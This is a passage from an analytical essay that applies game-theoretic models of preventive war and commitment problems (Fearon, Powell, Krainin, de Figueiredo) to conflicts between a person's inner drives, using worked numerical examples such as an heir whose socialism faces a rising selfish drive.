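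Fearon makes a similar argument about 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austria would have had to accept it, even if Russia never attacked Austria or Germany. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He thinks this reasoning made the Germans more willing to risk war but did not cause the war alone, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

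The Russian's socialism is in a similar position. Nothing suggests that the older man will try to eliminate what remains of it, and he may well give the village a school and be proud of it. In the running example, R would need at least 0.64 of the income after the jump, because a struggle would then be worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year to it. That leaves at most 0.36 for the peasants. The young man's document is meant to prevent this outcome, in which his ideal survives but receives only a small share of the income.

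A test for a preventive motive in a person should therefore examine what the rising drive would be able to insist on. The motive can be strong even if that drive would not try to destroy its rival.

### Powell's condition

In Fearon's model, R makes every demand, so it takes everything the drives save by not fighting. This assumption puts D at a disadvantage and makes peace look worse. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) gives a condition that holds regardless of who makes the offers or in what order.

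Write M_D(now) for D's lock-in payoff this year, M_R(now) for R's, and M_R(next) for R's lock-in payoff next year. T is the total value of all benefits from now on, which is 25 at the start of any year. Consider any plan in which the drives never fight. From next year on it must give R at least M_R(next), since R would otherwise do better by fighting then. So the most D can have is this year's whole income plus the discounted value of what R cannot claim later. D does better by fighting now if

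M_D(now) > 1 + δ[T − M_R(next)]

This year's income plus the discounted value of all later income is just the total, so 1 + δT = T. The condition then becomes

**M_D(now) + δM_R(next) > T**

In words, what D can secure today and what R will be able to secure next year, discounted by one year, add up to more than there is. No division can satisfy both claims. Subtracting M_R(now) from each side gives a version that refers directly to the shift in power:

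δM_R(next) − M_R(now) > T − [M_D(now) + M_R(now)]

Conflict is certain when the growth in R's lock-in payoff, discounted by a year, is larger than the bargaining surplus.

For the Russian, D's lock-in payoff is now 0.8 × 0.8 × 25 = 16, and R's is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4. Next year R's will rise to 0.8 × 0.8 × 25 = 16. The three versions of the condition give the following figures.

| Comparison | Left side | Right side |
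|---|---|---|
| Suppression now against the best credible peace | 16.00 | 9.64 |
| The two claims against the total | 31.36 | 25.00 |
| The shift against the bargaining surplus | 11.36 | 5.00 |

The gap is 6.36 in every row because the rows are the same inequality rearranged. It is how much D prefers suppression to the best peace it could find credible.

The same reasoning proves that conflict is certain. An *equilibrium* is a pair of plans in which neither side can gain by changing its own plan alone. Any plan without a struggle must leave R its claim from next year on, and what remains for D is too small to stop D from fighting today, so no peaceful plan can be an equilibrium. D also could not gain by waiting a year to fight, because a later struggle would waste part of the total while R could still secure just as much.

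Powell also checks the case where power stays constant. R's claim next year is then the same size as its claim now, but worth slightly less after discounting. In the running example, the left side would be 0.96 × 4 − 4 = −0.16, which is less than the surplus of 5. D therefore has no reason to suppress R preventively unless R's power is going to grow, however powerful R already is.

### What both drives lose

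Suppression is a bad result even though D is right to choose it. It is worth 16 to D and 4 to R, and it destroys 5. If a court could make the man keep to an agreement that gave him a quarter of the income every year and the peasants the rest, this would be worth 18.75 to D and 6.25 to R, so both drives would be better off than under suppression.

Without a court, the agreement fails in its second year, because R could then get 16 through a struggle but only 6.25 under the agreement. D can work this out in advance.

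R could try to transfer income sooner, but only one year's income is available in the first year, and D needs 16 years' worth. R would have to hand over its whole income for about twenty-five years to match what D can get by suppression, but after one year R gains the power to stop. Powell finds the same difficulty in models of coups and civil wars, where a temporarily weak side cannot pay enough at once to buy off a stronger one.

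### How large a jump is enough

Let Δ be the size of the jump, so that R's chance of winning goes from p to p + Δ. Putting the lock-in payoffs into Powell's condition and multiplying by 1 − δ gives

(1 − p)(1 − d) + δ(p + Δ)(1 − d) > 1

Dividing by 1 − d and collecting terms gives the threshold:

**δΔ > d/(1 − d) + (1 − δ)p**

With d at 0.2, the first term on the right is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the second is 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008. Dividing their sum by 0.96 gives a jump of about 0.27, so conflict is certain if R's chance of winning will rise from 0.2 to more than about 0.47 in a year. The Russian's inheritance raises it by 0.6, more than twice the jump needed.

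The first term, d/(1 − d), is the ratio of what a struggle destroys to what it leaves for the winner. The second reflects the only real concession R can make in advance, which is to give up its own share for this year. When both drives are patient, one year's share hardly matters, so the threshold is close to the first term.

A higher cost of suppression discourages conflict in two ways. It lowers what D can gain by striking now. It also lowers what R could gain by a struggle later, so R can credibly leave D more. The next table keeps the jump from 0.2 to 0.8 and changes only the cost.

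| Cost of suppression, d | Suppression now, for D | Best credible peace, for D | Smallest jump that makes conflict certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.00 | 7.72 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 16.00 | 9.64 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 14.00 | 11.56 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 12.00 | 13.48 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 10.00 | 15.40 | none is large enough |

The Russian's socialism has reason to strike only if the struggle would destroy less than about 36 per cent of future benefits. If it would destroy half or more, no jump could make conflict certain, because the threshold would be above 1 and a probability cannot rise by more than that. An ascetic who ruins his health to defeat one appetite probably destroys too much by this standard. A lifetime casino ban does a gambler very little harm, so even a modest expected rise in the wish to gamble could justify it.

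R's starting strength also matters, because a drive that is already strong has little room to rise. With d at 0.2 and δ at 0.96, no further jump can exceed the threshold once R's chance of winning is above 0.71. A rising drive is most exposed to preventive conflict while it is still weak but its future strength is already obvious.

Powell is cautious about how often power shifts this fast. In earlier work he suggested that differences in economic growth between countries are too small to cause wars through this mechanism, though he admits that realistic values are very hard to find for such a simple model. Legislatures fit the mechanism better because a party that wins a majority gains large powers at once and may lose them at the next election. The direct evidence for the mechanism is also strongest in legislatures.

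Inheriting an estate is a sudden change, more like winning an election than like economic growth. Leaving a strict religious community or coming home from military service may also change, within days, what a person can do. A new hobby that grows over ten years does so in much smaller steps, and a separate calculation is needed to tell whether small steps remove the motive for preventive conflict.

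### Who sets the terms

Conflict is certain above Powell's threshold. Below it, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because D may not get the best terms that R could credibly grant.

Suppose R makes all the demands, as in Fearon's model, but a struggle still destroys a fifth of all benefits. After the jump, R will leave D only the 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 a year that D could expect from fighting. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.96 × 0.16 × 25 = 4.84 to D instead of 9.64. D would strike in either case here, but the difference matters for smaller shifts. A jump of about 0.02 is enough to make D fight if R sets the terms, whereas the jump has to exceed 0.27 if D can get the best credible terms.

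For example, suppose R's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.4. When R sets the terms, D's later share is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so peace is worth 12.52 to D, less than the 16 it gets from suppression. When D sets the terms, it can keep 0.68 a year, because R would get only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from a struggle. Peace is then worth 17.32 to D, so it has no reason to suppress R.

Fearon notes that the declining side also has a commitment problem. He argues that if it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept a larger demand, its bargaining power would not fall and it would not need to attack now. His argument holds for the jump to 0.4, where D could use such a threat to get its 0.68, but not for the jump to 0.8. R would rather fight than take less than 0.64, so even if R fully believed the threat, D could get no more than 0.36 a year, and peace would still be worth only 9.64 to D.

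So it matters how a person settles conflicts between two drives after the shift. A landowner who decides afresh every year, thinking only of his own comfort, is close to the case in which R sets the terms. One who feels he must justify every rouble he keeps from the peasants may leave D nearly everything that R can spare. Someone who cannot tell which kind of man he will become has a motive to act early even when the expected shift is fairly small.

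The kind of cost also matters. Powell points out that a one-off cost becomes negligible relative to the total benefits as δ approaches 1. A cost of 4 is 16 per cent of the total when δ is 0.96 and the total is 25, but only 4 per cent when δ is 0.99 and the total is 100. He thinks it may be more natural to assume that fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, a loss that stays significant however patient the parties are.

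People can suffer a one-time loss, such as a lawyer's fee, or a recurring one. A man who gives up alcohol by cutting off all his old friends, for example, may miss them every year. If the loss happens only once, very patient drives can have reason to fight over quite small shifts, even when D gets the best terms available.

### Drives with unequal patience

Fearon and Powell give both sides the same discount factor. Drives probably differ in patience far more than governments do, so it is useful to let D and R have their own values of δ.

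After the jump, R can get an average of 0.64 a year by fighting. An agreed share of 0.64 a year gives it the same amount at the same dates, so R is indifferent between the two however much it discounts the future. D can keep at most 0.36 a year.

D's choice then looks like an investment. If it keeps the peace, it can have 1 this year and 0.36 in every later year. If it suppresses R, it can expect 0.64 in every year, including this one. Suppression costs D 0.36 now and earns it 0.28 a year from next year on. This pays if

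0.28 × δ/(1 − δ) > 0.36

which holds when D's discount factor is above 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625. At 0.96 the later gains are worth 6.72, far more than the 0.36 they cost. At 0.5 they are worth 0.28 and D keeps the peace. A wholly myopic drive, with a discount factor of 0, gives the later years no weight and never strikes, however steep its coming decline.

R's patience matters again if the drives can agree on shares that change from year to year. Suppose D's discount factor is 0.6 and R's is 0.96. Suppression is worth 0.64/0.4 = 1.6 to D, and the fixed share is worth 1.54, so D strikes. But R could leave D the whole income for one more year and take two thirds from then on. Measured from next year, this is worth 0.96 × 2/3 × 25 = 16 to R, as much as a struggle. It is worth 1.9 to D, more than suppression, so D no longer has a reason to strike. A patient rising drive can thus keep an impatient rival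 from striking by giving it more income early and less later. This does not work when D is the more patient of the two, because D would be giving up later income, which it values highly, for a little more at the start.

Extreme impatience in R has the opposite effect. If R cares only about this year, it will not accept less than the 0.16 it could get by fighting now, even for the sake of peace next year. That leaves D with at most 0.84 in the first year instead of 1. A patient D loses little by this, but a less patient D may now strike when it otherwise would not, because the discount factor above which D strikes falls from 0.5625 to about 0.42.

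Patience is usually associated with cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, players cooperate only if they care enough about later rounds. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley cites Streich and Levy on a contrasting case, in which a declining state has more reason to go to war at once if it cares more about the future. Similarly, the patience that keeps a dieter to her diet may also lead her to throw out all her biscuits before a friend who bakes comes to visit.

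The comment about the hung-over partygoer under *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* reaches a similar conclusion without a model. In it, only her wish to be productive looks far enough ahead to have a reason to disempower its rival. *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* applies a related idea to capable agents more generally. A person who ignores free money on Tuesdays will be annoyed about it on Wednesday and try to correct the habit. Gillen argues that long-term goals create an incentive to combine or remove goals that appear only in certain contexts, though the strength of the incentive varies.

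The bargaining model supports the asymmetry, but it also shows that far-sightedness alone is not enough. D's patience only determines how much weight D gives to later gains, and there may be no such gains if the shift is small or the struggle very destructive. The model also distinguishes Gillen's two outcomes, since combining goals corresponds to a settlement and removing one to suppression. A long-term goal has reason to prefer removal only when the other goal's promises are worth less to it than a struggle.

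This helps answer the commenter's question of why so many people go on drinking for years. If the wish to drink is hard to suppress completely, as the comment suggests, then in the model R already has a good chance of surviving any attempt to remove it. Suppose this chance is 0.55 today and will be 0.8 once the woman moves in with friends who drink. Suppression would bring her wish to be productive 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 a year, the same amount it could keep in peace after the move. It would give up income this year and gain nothing later, so no amount of patience would make the attempt worthwhile. Even if she sincerely regrets every hangover, she might therefore have no good reason to try for lifelong abstinence.

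The commenter also suggests that the wish to drink becomes less short-sighted over time. If peace would give the wish a fixed share, this does not change the case for suppressing it, but it does change what the wish can lead her to do on evenings when it is the stronger drive. If the wish is purely short-sighted, she has another beer. If it extends to next year's parties, she might sign a lease above a bar, or she might drink only on Saturdays so that her more sober side has less to object to.

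## Testing a slow rise in influence

Suppose the trustee hands the young Russian a few more farms every year instead of the whole inheritance at once, and the young man's socialism also fades a little each year. R's chance of winning a struggle then climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 in equal steps. As before, a struggle destroys a fifth of all benefits, δ is 0.96 and all income from now on is worth 25.

Many changes in people are gradual, unlike a sudden inheritance. For example, a teacher who paints during the summer holidays may take on slightly more school work every year until hardly any summer is left for painting.

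### Why small steps seemed safe

*In the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1999), as Powell later summarised it, models a declining state and a rising state bargaining over territory. In each period the declining state either attacks or proposes a division. The rising state can accept the proposal, fight, or refuse and leave the existing division in place. The rising state's chance of winning a war grows by Δ each period for a set number of periods, then stays constant. Fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by c₁ per period and the rising state's by c₂.

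War is certain in this model if

δΔ > (1 − δ)p + c₁ + δc₂

For patient states, this means war is certain if the rising state gains more in a single period than the two sides together would lose by fighting. If each step is smaller, the declining state can make a small concession every period, giving its rival just enough to make fighting unattractive and keeping everything the two sides save by avoiding war. Powell (2012) similarly concluded that factions competing for control of a state fight when power shifts rapidly and make deals when it shifts slowly or not at all.

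The one-step test gives the same impression for the Russian. R's chance of winning has to jump by more than about 0.27 in a year to make conflict certain. The full rise of 0.6 meets this condition if it takes one or two years, but not if it takes three, because each yearly step is then only 0.2.

However, the test looks only one year ahead, so it overstates the value of peace to D. Suppose the rise takes fourteen years. Next year R's chance of winning will be about 0.243, and a struggle will be worth 4.86 to it. R could instead take nothing for another thirteen years and then insist on the 16 that its full strength will be worth. Valued from next year, waiting is worth 9.41, almost twice as much as fighting, so R would have no reason to accept a deal worth only 4.86. The one-step test assumes that R might accept such a deal, which would leave D with as much as 20.34, measured from today.

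### Krainin's condition

Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, removes this limitation by letting the shift unfold over any number of periods. The resulting condition guarantees war in more cases than earlier ones did, including some in which power shifts slowly but persistently. The derivation for drives has four steps:

1. Choose any future year, k years from now. In that year R will be able to secure M_R(k) by a struggle, so a plan in which the drives never fight must give R at least that much from then on.
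2. Measured from today, this claim is worth δᵏM_R(k). D can have at most what is left of the total, T − δᵏM_R(k), even if R takes nothing before year k.
3. This limit applies to every future year, so the year in which R's discounted claim is largest decides how good peace can be for D.
4. If D can secure more than that by fighting now, no peaceful plan can be an equilibrium.

Conflict is therefore certain if

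**M_D(now) + the largest value of δᵏM_R(k) > T**

The only change from the one-step condition is that R's claim next year has been replaced by its largest discounted claim in any later year. Writing p₀ for R's chance of winning now and pₖ for its chance k years from now, and putting in the lock-in payoffs, gives a simpler version:

**δᵏpₖ − p₀ > d/(1 − d) for at least one k**

For the Russian, the right side is 0.25. The largest discounted claim comes at the end of the rise, when R's lock-in payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 × 25 = 16. The table compares a fourteen-year rise with a fifteen-year one.

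| | Fourteen years | Fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each step | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| Weight today of a benefit in the final year | 0.565 | 0.542 |
| R's final claim, measured from today | 9.03 | 8.67 |
| D's claim today | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| Sum of the two claims | 25.03 | 24.67 |
| Total to be divided | 25.00 | 25.00 |

If the rise takes fourteen years, the two claims add up to slightly more than the total available, so the drives cannot keep the peace. If it takes fifteen, the claims fit within the total, and the condition for conflict is not met. It is also not met at any later point in the fifteen-year rise, because D's position weakens faster than R's final claim comes closer.

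In the fourteen-year case, D gains only 0.03 by striking, less than two weeks' income, and a small error in its forecast could easily cancel that. If the rise takes seven years, peace is worth at most 12.98 to D while suppression is still worth 16, so D gains at least three years' income by striking.

The result again depends heavily on how much suppression destroys. If a struggle destroyed a tenth of all benefits, conflict would be certain for rises lasting up to twenty-four years, but the limit would fall to five years if it destroyed three tenths.

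The case with a cost of a tenth also shows why the condition uses the largest claim rather than the last. When the rise takes twenty-four years, R is strongest at the end, but the present value of its claim peaks at year sixteen or seventeen. After that, each further year of discounting lowers this value by more than R's added strength raises it. Testing only the final year would therefore miss the conflict.

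### How slow is slow?

In one example, a rising state starts with a one-in-three chance of winning, δ is still 0.96, and war still destroys a fifth of the benefits. If the whole shift happens in one step, the state's chance of winning has to grow by 82 per cent, to about 0.61, before war is certain. If the shift takes twelve periods, growth of about 9 per cent a period makes war certain.

Growth of 6 per cent a period for ten periods is not enough to trigger preventive conflict, though it raises the state's chance to about 0.60, almost the same level as the single jump. Discounted over ten periods, 0.60 counts as only 0.40 today. This is 0.06 more than the starting chance of 0.33, but the difference would have to exceed 0.25.

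So a gradual shift can prevent a conflict that a sudden shift of the same size would cause. But the growth in this example is slow only in a limited sense, since at 9 per cent a period it nearly triples the state's chance of winning in twelve periods, to about 0.95. Much slower growth could not make war certain here, however long it lasted, because from the fourteenth period onwards even certain victory would be too heavily discounted.

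Whether a shift in power makes conflict certain depends on how fast it happens compared with how fast the parties discount the future. The next table shows, for different levels of patience, the longest that a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 in equal yearly steps can take and still make conflict certain, with d still at 0.2.

| Discount factor, δ | Longest rise that makes conflict certain |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 years |
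| 0.96 | 14 years |
| 0.99 | 57 years |
| 0.999 | 575 years |

As δ approaches 1, discounting disappears and only the total rise matters. Conflict is then certain whenever R's chance of winning will eventually rise by more than d/(1 − d), however slowly. In the running example, that threshold is 0.25. A rise from 0.2 to 0.8 exceeds it, so however slow the rise, enough patience makes conflict certain. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 is too small for Krainin's condition to hold at any level of patience.

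This is because a struggle causes D a one-time loss, while R's growth causes a permanent one. A very patient D puts hardly any weight on the years during the rise and almost all of it on the permanent division that follows.

Unlike a one-step test, Krainin's condition gives the same result whether a rise is measured in months or years. Suppose the sudden jump of 0.6 in the previous section is really a rise of 0.05 a month for a year. A one-step test applied month by month would show no danger, because 0.05 is far below the threshold of about 0.25, even though nothing about the man or his estates would be different. Under Krainin's condition, shorter periods make the steps smaller but also bring the monthly discount factor closer to 1, and the two changes cancel out. Twelve months ahead, R's chance of 0.8 still counts as 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.768 today. That is 0.568 more than its present 0.2, so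 conflict is as certain as before. Similarly, the limit for a slow rise stays at about fourteen years in either unit.

The motive also disappears if R's influence grows slowly enough. With δ at 0.96, a claim that grows by less than about 4.2 per cent a year loses more through discounting than it gains. If R's chance of winning never grows faster than that, its largest discounted claim is always the present one. The two lock-in payoffs then add up to 20 and leave the usual surplus of 5. At 4.2 per cent a year, R would need about thirty-four years to get from 0.2 to 0.8. Powell's idea of a series of small concessions works here, because R gains nothing by holding out for its later strength.

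### What separates the two models

Unlike Krainin's model, Powell's 1999 model includes an existing division of territory. Powell uses the model mainly to study a declining state that does not know how costly its rival would find a war, whereas both sides in Krainin's model have complete information throughout.

Neither of these differences explains why the two reach different conclusions about small steps. One can check this by putting Krainin's comparison into Powell's 1999 payoffs, where each side loses a fixed amount per period by fighting. War is then certain if

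δᵏpₖ − p₀ > c₁ + δᵏc₂

for some k. When the states are very patient, this holds if the total rise is larger than the two costs combined, whereas Powell compared those costs with the rise in a single period. If each side loses 0.1 per period, a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 guarantees war even if it takes twenty years. Powell's one-period test already fails to detect the danger when the rise takes three.

Powell's condition is still correct, since a jump that meets it does lead to war, but a rise that doesn't meet it isn't necessarily peaceful. Krainin sees the result as connecting bargaining models with Power Transition Theory, an older approach to explaining war that emphasises long-term shifts in power.

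### When the struggle comes

Krainin's condition guarantees that a struggle will happen before R reaches the strength in question, but it does not determine when. If R rises steadily, the struggle usually starts immediately. Powell (1996) reasons in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, with Britain in the 1930s in mind, that if there is going to be a war, a declining state prefers to fight sooner because it is getting weaker.

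The Russian's socialism is in the same position when the farms change hands steadily. Suppose the rise takes fourteen years and D waits one year before striking. Even if D gets all of the first year's income, the delay reduces its expected total from 16 to 15.54.

Waiting can also remove the reason to strike. In the fourteen-year case, D no longer has reason to strike after one year. Its chance of winning has fallen, and a struggle is worth 15.14 to it, less than the 15.59 it would get from the best credible peace. If the rise takes seven years, D has reason to strike at the start of any of the first three years, but from the fourth year on it does better to accept the best terms it can get. So a teacher who notices only after several years that school is crowding out her painting may have less reason to resign than she had at the beginning, because resigning can no longer prevent the part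 of the loss that has already happened.

Krainin also shows that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay, which can happen if the growth is still far off. Suppose the Russian learns that he will inherit everything in twenty years, and that R's chance of winning will stay at 0.2 until then. R's future claim of 16 is worth only 7.07 today, so the two claims add up to 23.07, and a comparison made today does not indicate conflict. But in the last year before the inheritance, the comparison is the same as in the previous section, where conflict is certain.

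D has no reason to strike earlier than that. R is not getting stronger in the meantime and will accept 0.16 of the income, which leaves D with 0.84 a year, whereas suppression would bring D only 0.64. The drives can therefore share the income for nineteen years and fight in the twentieth, even though both know from the start that they will. Powell's preference for fighting sooner does not apply because D does not weaken until the inheritance.

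A long period without conflict between two drives is therefore weak evidence that they have been reconciled. A man may enjoy both his music and his modest salary as a clerk for years, then suddenly sell his piano a few months before a promotion he has expected all along.

### When the rising drive sets the terms

Krainin's condition is sufficient for conflict but not necessary, so a rise that doesn't meet it may still lead to conflict. Like the one-step condition, it assumes that D gets the best terms R can credibly grant.

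D can expect to do worse if R makes all the offers. Powell analyzes a model of this kind in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. In it, the rising side gives its opponent no more than the opponent could get by fighting, and it cannot offer more in any period than there is to divide.

For drives, this means that D can look forward to no more than its own lock-in payoff next year. The best R can do now is to give D all of this year's income. D strikes if

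M_D(now) > 1 + δM_D(next)

If the rise takes twenty years, each step is 0.03, and D's lock-in payoff falls from 16 now to 15.4 next year. Even if D gets all of this year's income, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.96 × 15.4 = 15.78 to it, so it strikes. Krainin's condition fails for a rise this slow, because D would have kept the peace if it could count on better terms later.

The same calculation gives a limit of thirty-one years for the rise from 0.2 to 0.8, more than twice the fourteen-year limit when D gets the best credible terms. A smaller rise, from 0.2 to 0.4, can never satisfy Krainin's condition in the running example, but if R makes all the offers, D strikes even when this rise takes ten years.

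A steady rise in the running example can therefore have three outcomes:

- up to fourteen years, the drives fight whoever sets the terms
- from fifteen to thirty-one years, they can keep the peace if D sets the terms but not if R does
- from thirty-two years on, D gains nothing by striking in either case.

In the middle range, whether the teacher has reason to resign depends less on how fast her school work is growing than on whether the job or the painting will determine how she balances the two once the job dominates her life.

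Even a very slow rise can lead to fighting when there is little to share. In Powell's model, the amount to be divided varies from one period to the next, and fighting is more likely when it is small because the rising side then has less to offer. Suppose R sets the terms and the Russian will take forty years to gain control of the estates. D's lock-in payoff next year will be 15.7, or 15.07 measured from today, so R must offer D about 0.93 of this year's income to keep the peace, which it can do in a normal year.

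Now suppose a bad harvest reduces this year's income to 0.7, with normal harvests expected afterwards. Suppression is worth 15.81 to D, because D loses little by fighting over a poor crop. Even if R gives up the entire harvest, peace is worth only 15.77 to D, so D strikes. In Powell's version, fighting destroys all of the current benefits, so a bad year lowers the loss from fighting even more.

The harvest has not changed either drive's chance of winning. Similarly, a person who gives up an old ambition during a miserable month may be responding to how little he has to enjoy now, as well as to a slow shift he had tolerated for years.

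### If the rising drive can stop growing

Krainin's condition assumes the rise will happen whatever the parties do. Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, change this assumption in Powell's 1999 model by making the rising state pay each time it builds up its military power. They also find that a long, slow shift can cause preventive war under complete information. But in cases where earlier research predicted war, they find a second equilibrium, which they call a grand bargain, in which the declining state makes a generous offer backed by a threat of war and the rising state stops building up its power.

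The Russian could make a similar bargain with himself if he were free to refuse the next group of farms. Suppose the transfer would take seven years. Under the bargain, he keeps a quarter of the income as long as he takes on no more farms, and the peasants get the rest. A court could have enforced the same terms in the case of the sudden inheritance, and they are worth 18.75 to D and 6.25 to R.

If R breaks the agreement and takes the first group of farms, D can strike the following year. R would then have this year's quarter and an expected 5.71 from the struggle, together worth 5.74 today. That is less than 6.25, so R does better to keep the agreement, provided D would in fact strike.

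After the first transfer, D would do better to fight, because suppression is worth 14.29 to D and the best credible peace is worth only 12.48, with six more transfers still to come. If the whole rise took fourteen years, D's threat to fight would be much weaker. After the first farms changed hands, D would do better to accept the best credible peace, and R could take advantage of this. A slower rise therefore gives D less reason to strike first, but also makes it harder for D to hold R to a promise to stop.

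## Testing influence that changes with the situation

The young Russian inherits once and never becomes landless again, but hunger rises before every meal and falls after it. Many other drives gain and lose influence in the same way. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* gives the example of the wish for a comfortable temperature, which occupies a person's attention only when he is too hot or too cold.

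Whether such changes lead to preventive conflict depends first on whether a drive can turn a temporary advantage into lasting control. A man who wants to lose weight isn't hungry after a large dinner, so he resolves to skip breakfast, but by eight the next morning he is hungry again and the resolution no longer holds him back. He can do little in one evening that would still restrain his appetite a month later. But if a motorcyclist has just escaped a crash, his fear may dominate for only a few days, and in that time he can sell the motorcycle and hand back his licence.

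### Fighting while the chance lasts

Powell compares three models of parties whose strength comes and goes. In one, Fearon asks why rebels fight a government that would rather share control of their region. At the start of each round the government is either strong or, with a small probability, weak, and both sides know which. It then proposes how to divide control for that round. The rebels must accept if the government is strong, but they can fight if it is weak. Each round of fighting ends in secession, a government victory or a stalemate, and after a stalemate either side can continue the war.

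A weak government would like to keep the peace by making concessions. But the rebels' chance of seceding for good is usually worth more to them than everything the region yields in one round, so the government would have to make concessions over many rounds. By the next round, the government will probably be strong again and have no reason to continue. The rebels can foresee this, so they fight while the government is weak.

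Some invented figures show how large the gap can be. Suppose the region yields 1 a year, δ is 0.96 and the government is weak in one year out of twenty. In each year of war, each side gets 0.3 and has a one-in-ten chance of winning outright. Fighting at every opportunity is worth about 15.2 to the rebels, starting from a year when the government is weak. Getting the whole region that year, plus everything the government can credibly promise to give up later, is worth only about 10.5 to them.

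*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) models a country with a poor majority and a rich elite. In a democracy, the poor set the tax rate and the rich can respond with a coup, which destroys part of that period's income. A coup costs less in a recession because there is less income to destroy. The poor can offer to cut taxes, but not below zero, and the recession will probably end soon. The rich would then no longer threaten a coup, so the poor would raise taxes again. If one period of low taxes isn't enough to compensate the rich for the later taxes, they stage a coup during the recession.

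The same problem arises when the elite rules. The poor are most likely to revolt in a recession, and they cannot rely on redistribution that the elite promises only while revolt is a threat. The elite may therefore give them the vote. A very unequal country can alternate between democracy and elite rule, as Argentina did. It introduced universal male suffrage in 1912 and had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, with returns to democracy in 1946, 1973 and 1983.

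Hard times can also leave a person with less to lose by taking a drastic step, as the Russian's bad harvest did. A woman who has just lost her job gives up less by emigrating than she would have a month earlier, and she knows that she will have more to lose again once she finds another job. Her wish to emigrate therefore has reason to act before then, even if it is no stronger than it was last year.

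### Restraint between parties that take turns

The third model, from *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, by de Figueiredo (2001), describes two political parties that can cancel each other's policies. Party A holds office in any period with probability γ, and party B with probability 1 − γ. The party in office puts its own policy into effect and decides whether to cancel the other's. In each period a party receives

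- 1 if only its own policy is in effect
- β, a number between 0 and 1, if both policies are in effect
- 0 if only the other party's policy is in effect.

If the parties always cancel each other's policies, A's average payoff is γ in the long run and B's is 1 − γ. If both show restraint, each gets an average of β. They can support this with a threat that if either party ever cancels a policy, neither will show restraint again. For very patient parties, mutual restraint is worthwhile if

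**β > max(γ, 1 − γ)**

The next table sets β at 0.7 and changes only how often A holds office.

| Average payoff per period | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, without restraint | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B, without restraint | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Each party, with restraint | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When the parties hold office equally often, both gain 0.2 from restraint. When A holds office only one period in ten, A would gain 0.6 from restraint but B would lose 0.2. A can punish B only by cancelling B's policy while in office, and A is in office too rarely to deter B.

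Discounting makes restraint slightly harder. With δ at 0.96 and γ at 0.1, B expects 1 + 0.96 × 0.9 × 25 = 22.6 if it cancels A's policy today, and 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 if it doesn't. With γ at 0.5, B can expect only 13 from cancelling. At these values of β and δ, restraint can last only if A is in office between about 31 and 69 per cent of the time.

The condition also implies that β is above 0.5, so the two policies together have to be worth more than either one alone. This is plausible if the parties care about different things. Bob's veganism and his loyalty to his family usually concern different parts of his life, so he can often satisfy both. Restraint is much harder to sustain between a wish to smoke and a wish never to smoke again.

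The equal payoffs from restraint also matter. With β at 0.7, the two policies are worth 1.4 in total. If A could scale back its policy so that B got 0.95 and A got 0.45, both would do better than without restraint, even with γ at 0.1. A drive that is rarely in charge is therefore more likely to be tolerated if it needs little. For example, the motorcyclist's love of riding might accept an annual brake inspection, but not a ban on motorways.

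### Why a rarely active drive binds the others

When a party holds office for the first time, it can also *insulate* its policy, for example by entrusting it to an agency whose procedures the courts will enforce. The other party can then never cancel the policy, but insulation makes it rigid and therefore less useful to the party that created it. An insulated policy is worth α, which is less than 1, when it is the only policy in effect, and αβ when both policies are in effect.

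Suppose A expects B to cancel any policy that it can. If A doesn't insulate its own, it gets 1 now and 1 again whenever it returns to office. If A does insulate, it gets α now and whenever it returns, and αβ in all the periods in between. Insulation is worthwhile if

α[1 − δ + δ(γ + β(1 − γ))] > 1 − δ + δγ

With β at 0.7 and δ at 0.96, this gives the following limits.

| Share of periods in office | Smallest α that makes insulation worthwhile | Largest acceptable loss |
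|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 7% |

A party that rules one period in ten would give up four fifths of its policy's value to make the policy permanent. A party that usually rules can soon restore anything its opponent cancels, so it would give up very little.

The political scientist Terry Moe had earlier attributed insulation to uncertainty about who would hold power next. In this model, however, uncertainty is greatest when γ is 0.5, which is also when restraint is easiest. A party has the most reason to insulate when it can be fairly sure of losing power.

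De Figueiredo gives American tariff policy as one example. Republicans controlled both houses in eighteen of the thirty Congresses from 1871 to 1931, and Democrats in only five. Republicans generally raised tariffs and Democrats cut them. When the Democrats returned to power, they passed a law in 1934 that gave the president control over tariffs, because presidents of either party tended to favour freer trade than Congress did. The Republicans, who could expect to be back in power before long, had never protected their own tariffs in this way.

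The motorcyclist's fear is like a political party that is seldom in office. If he keeps the motorcycle, his love of riding will be in charge again within a week or two and will stay in charge for years. The fear can have a lasting effect only if he acts now, so he may sell the motorcycle for half of what it is worth. His love of riding has no comparable reason to take drastic steps against the fear. A drastic act is therefore poor evidence that the drive behind it is usually strong, because the act may have been drastic precisely because that drive is rarely in charge.

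This reasoning assumes he knows his fear will fade. If he believes he will be just as frightened next spring, he can wait for a better price. He may still sell at once because he cannot bear to look at the motorcycle, but then he isn't acting preventively.

### Evidence from the line-item veto

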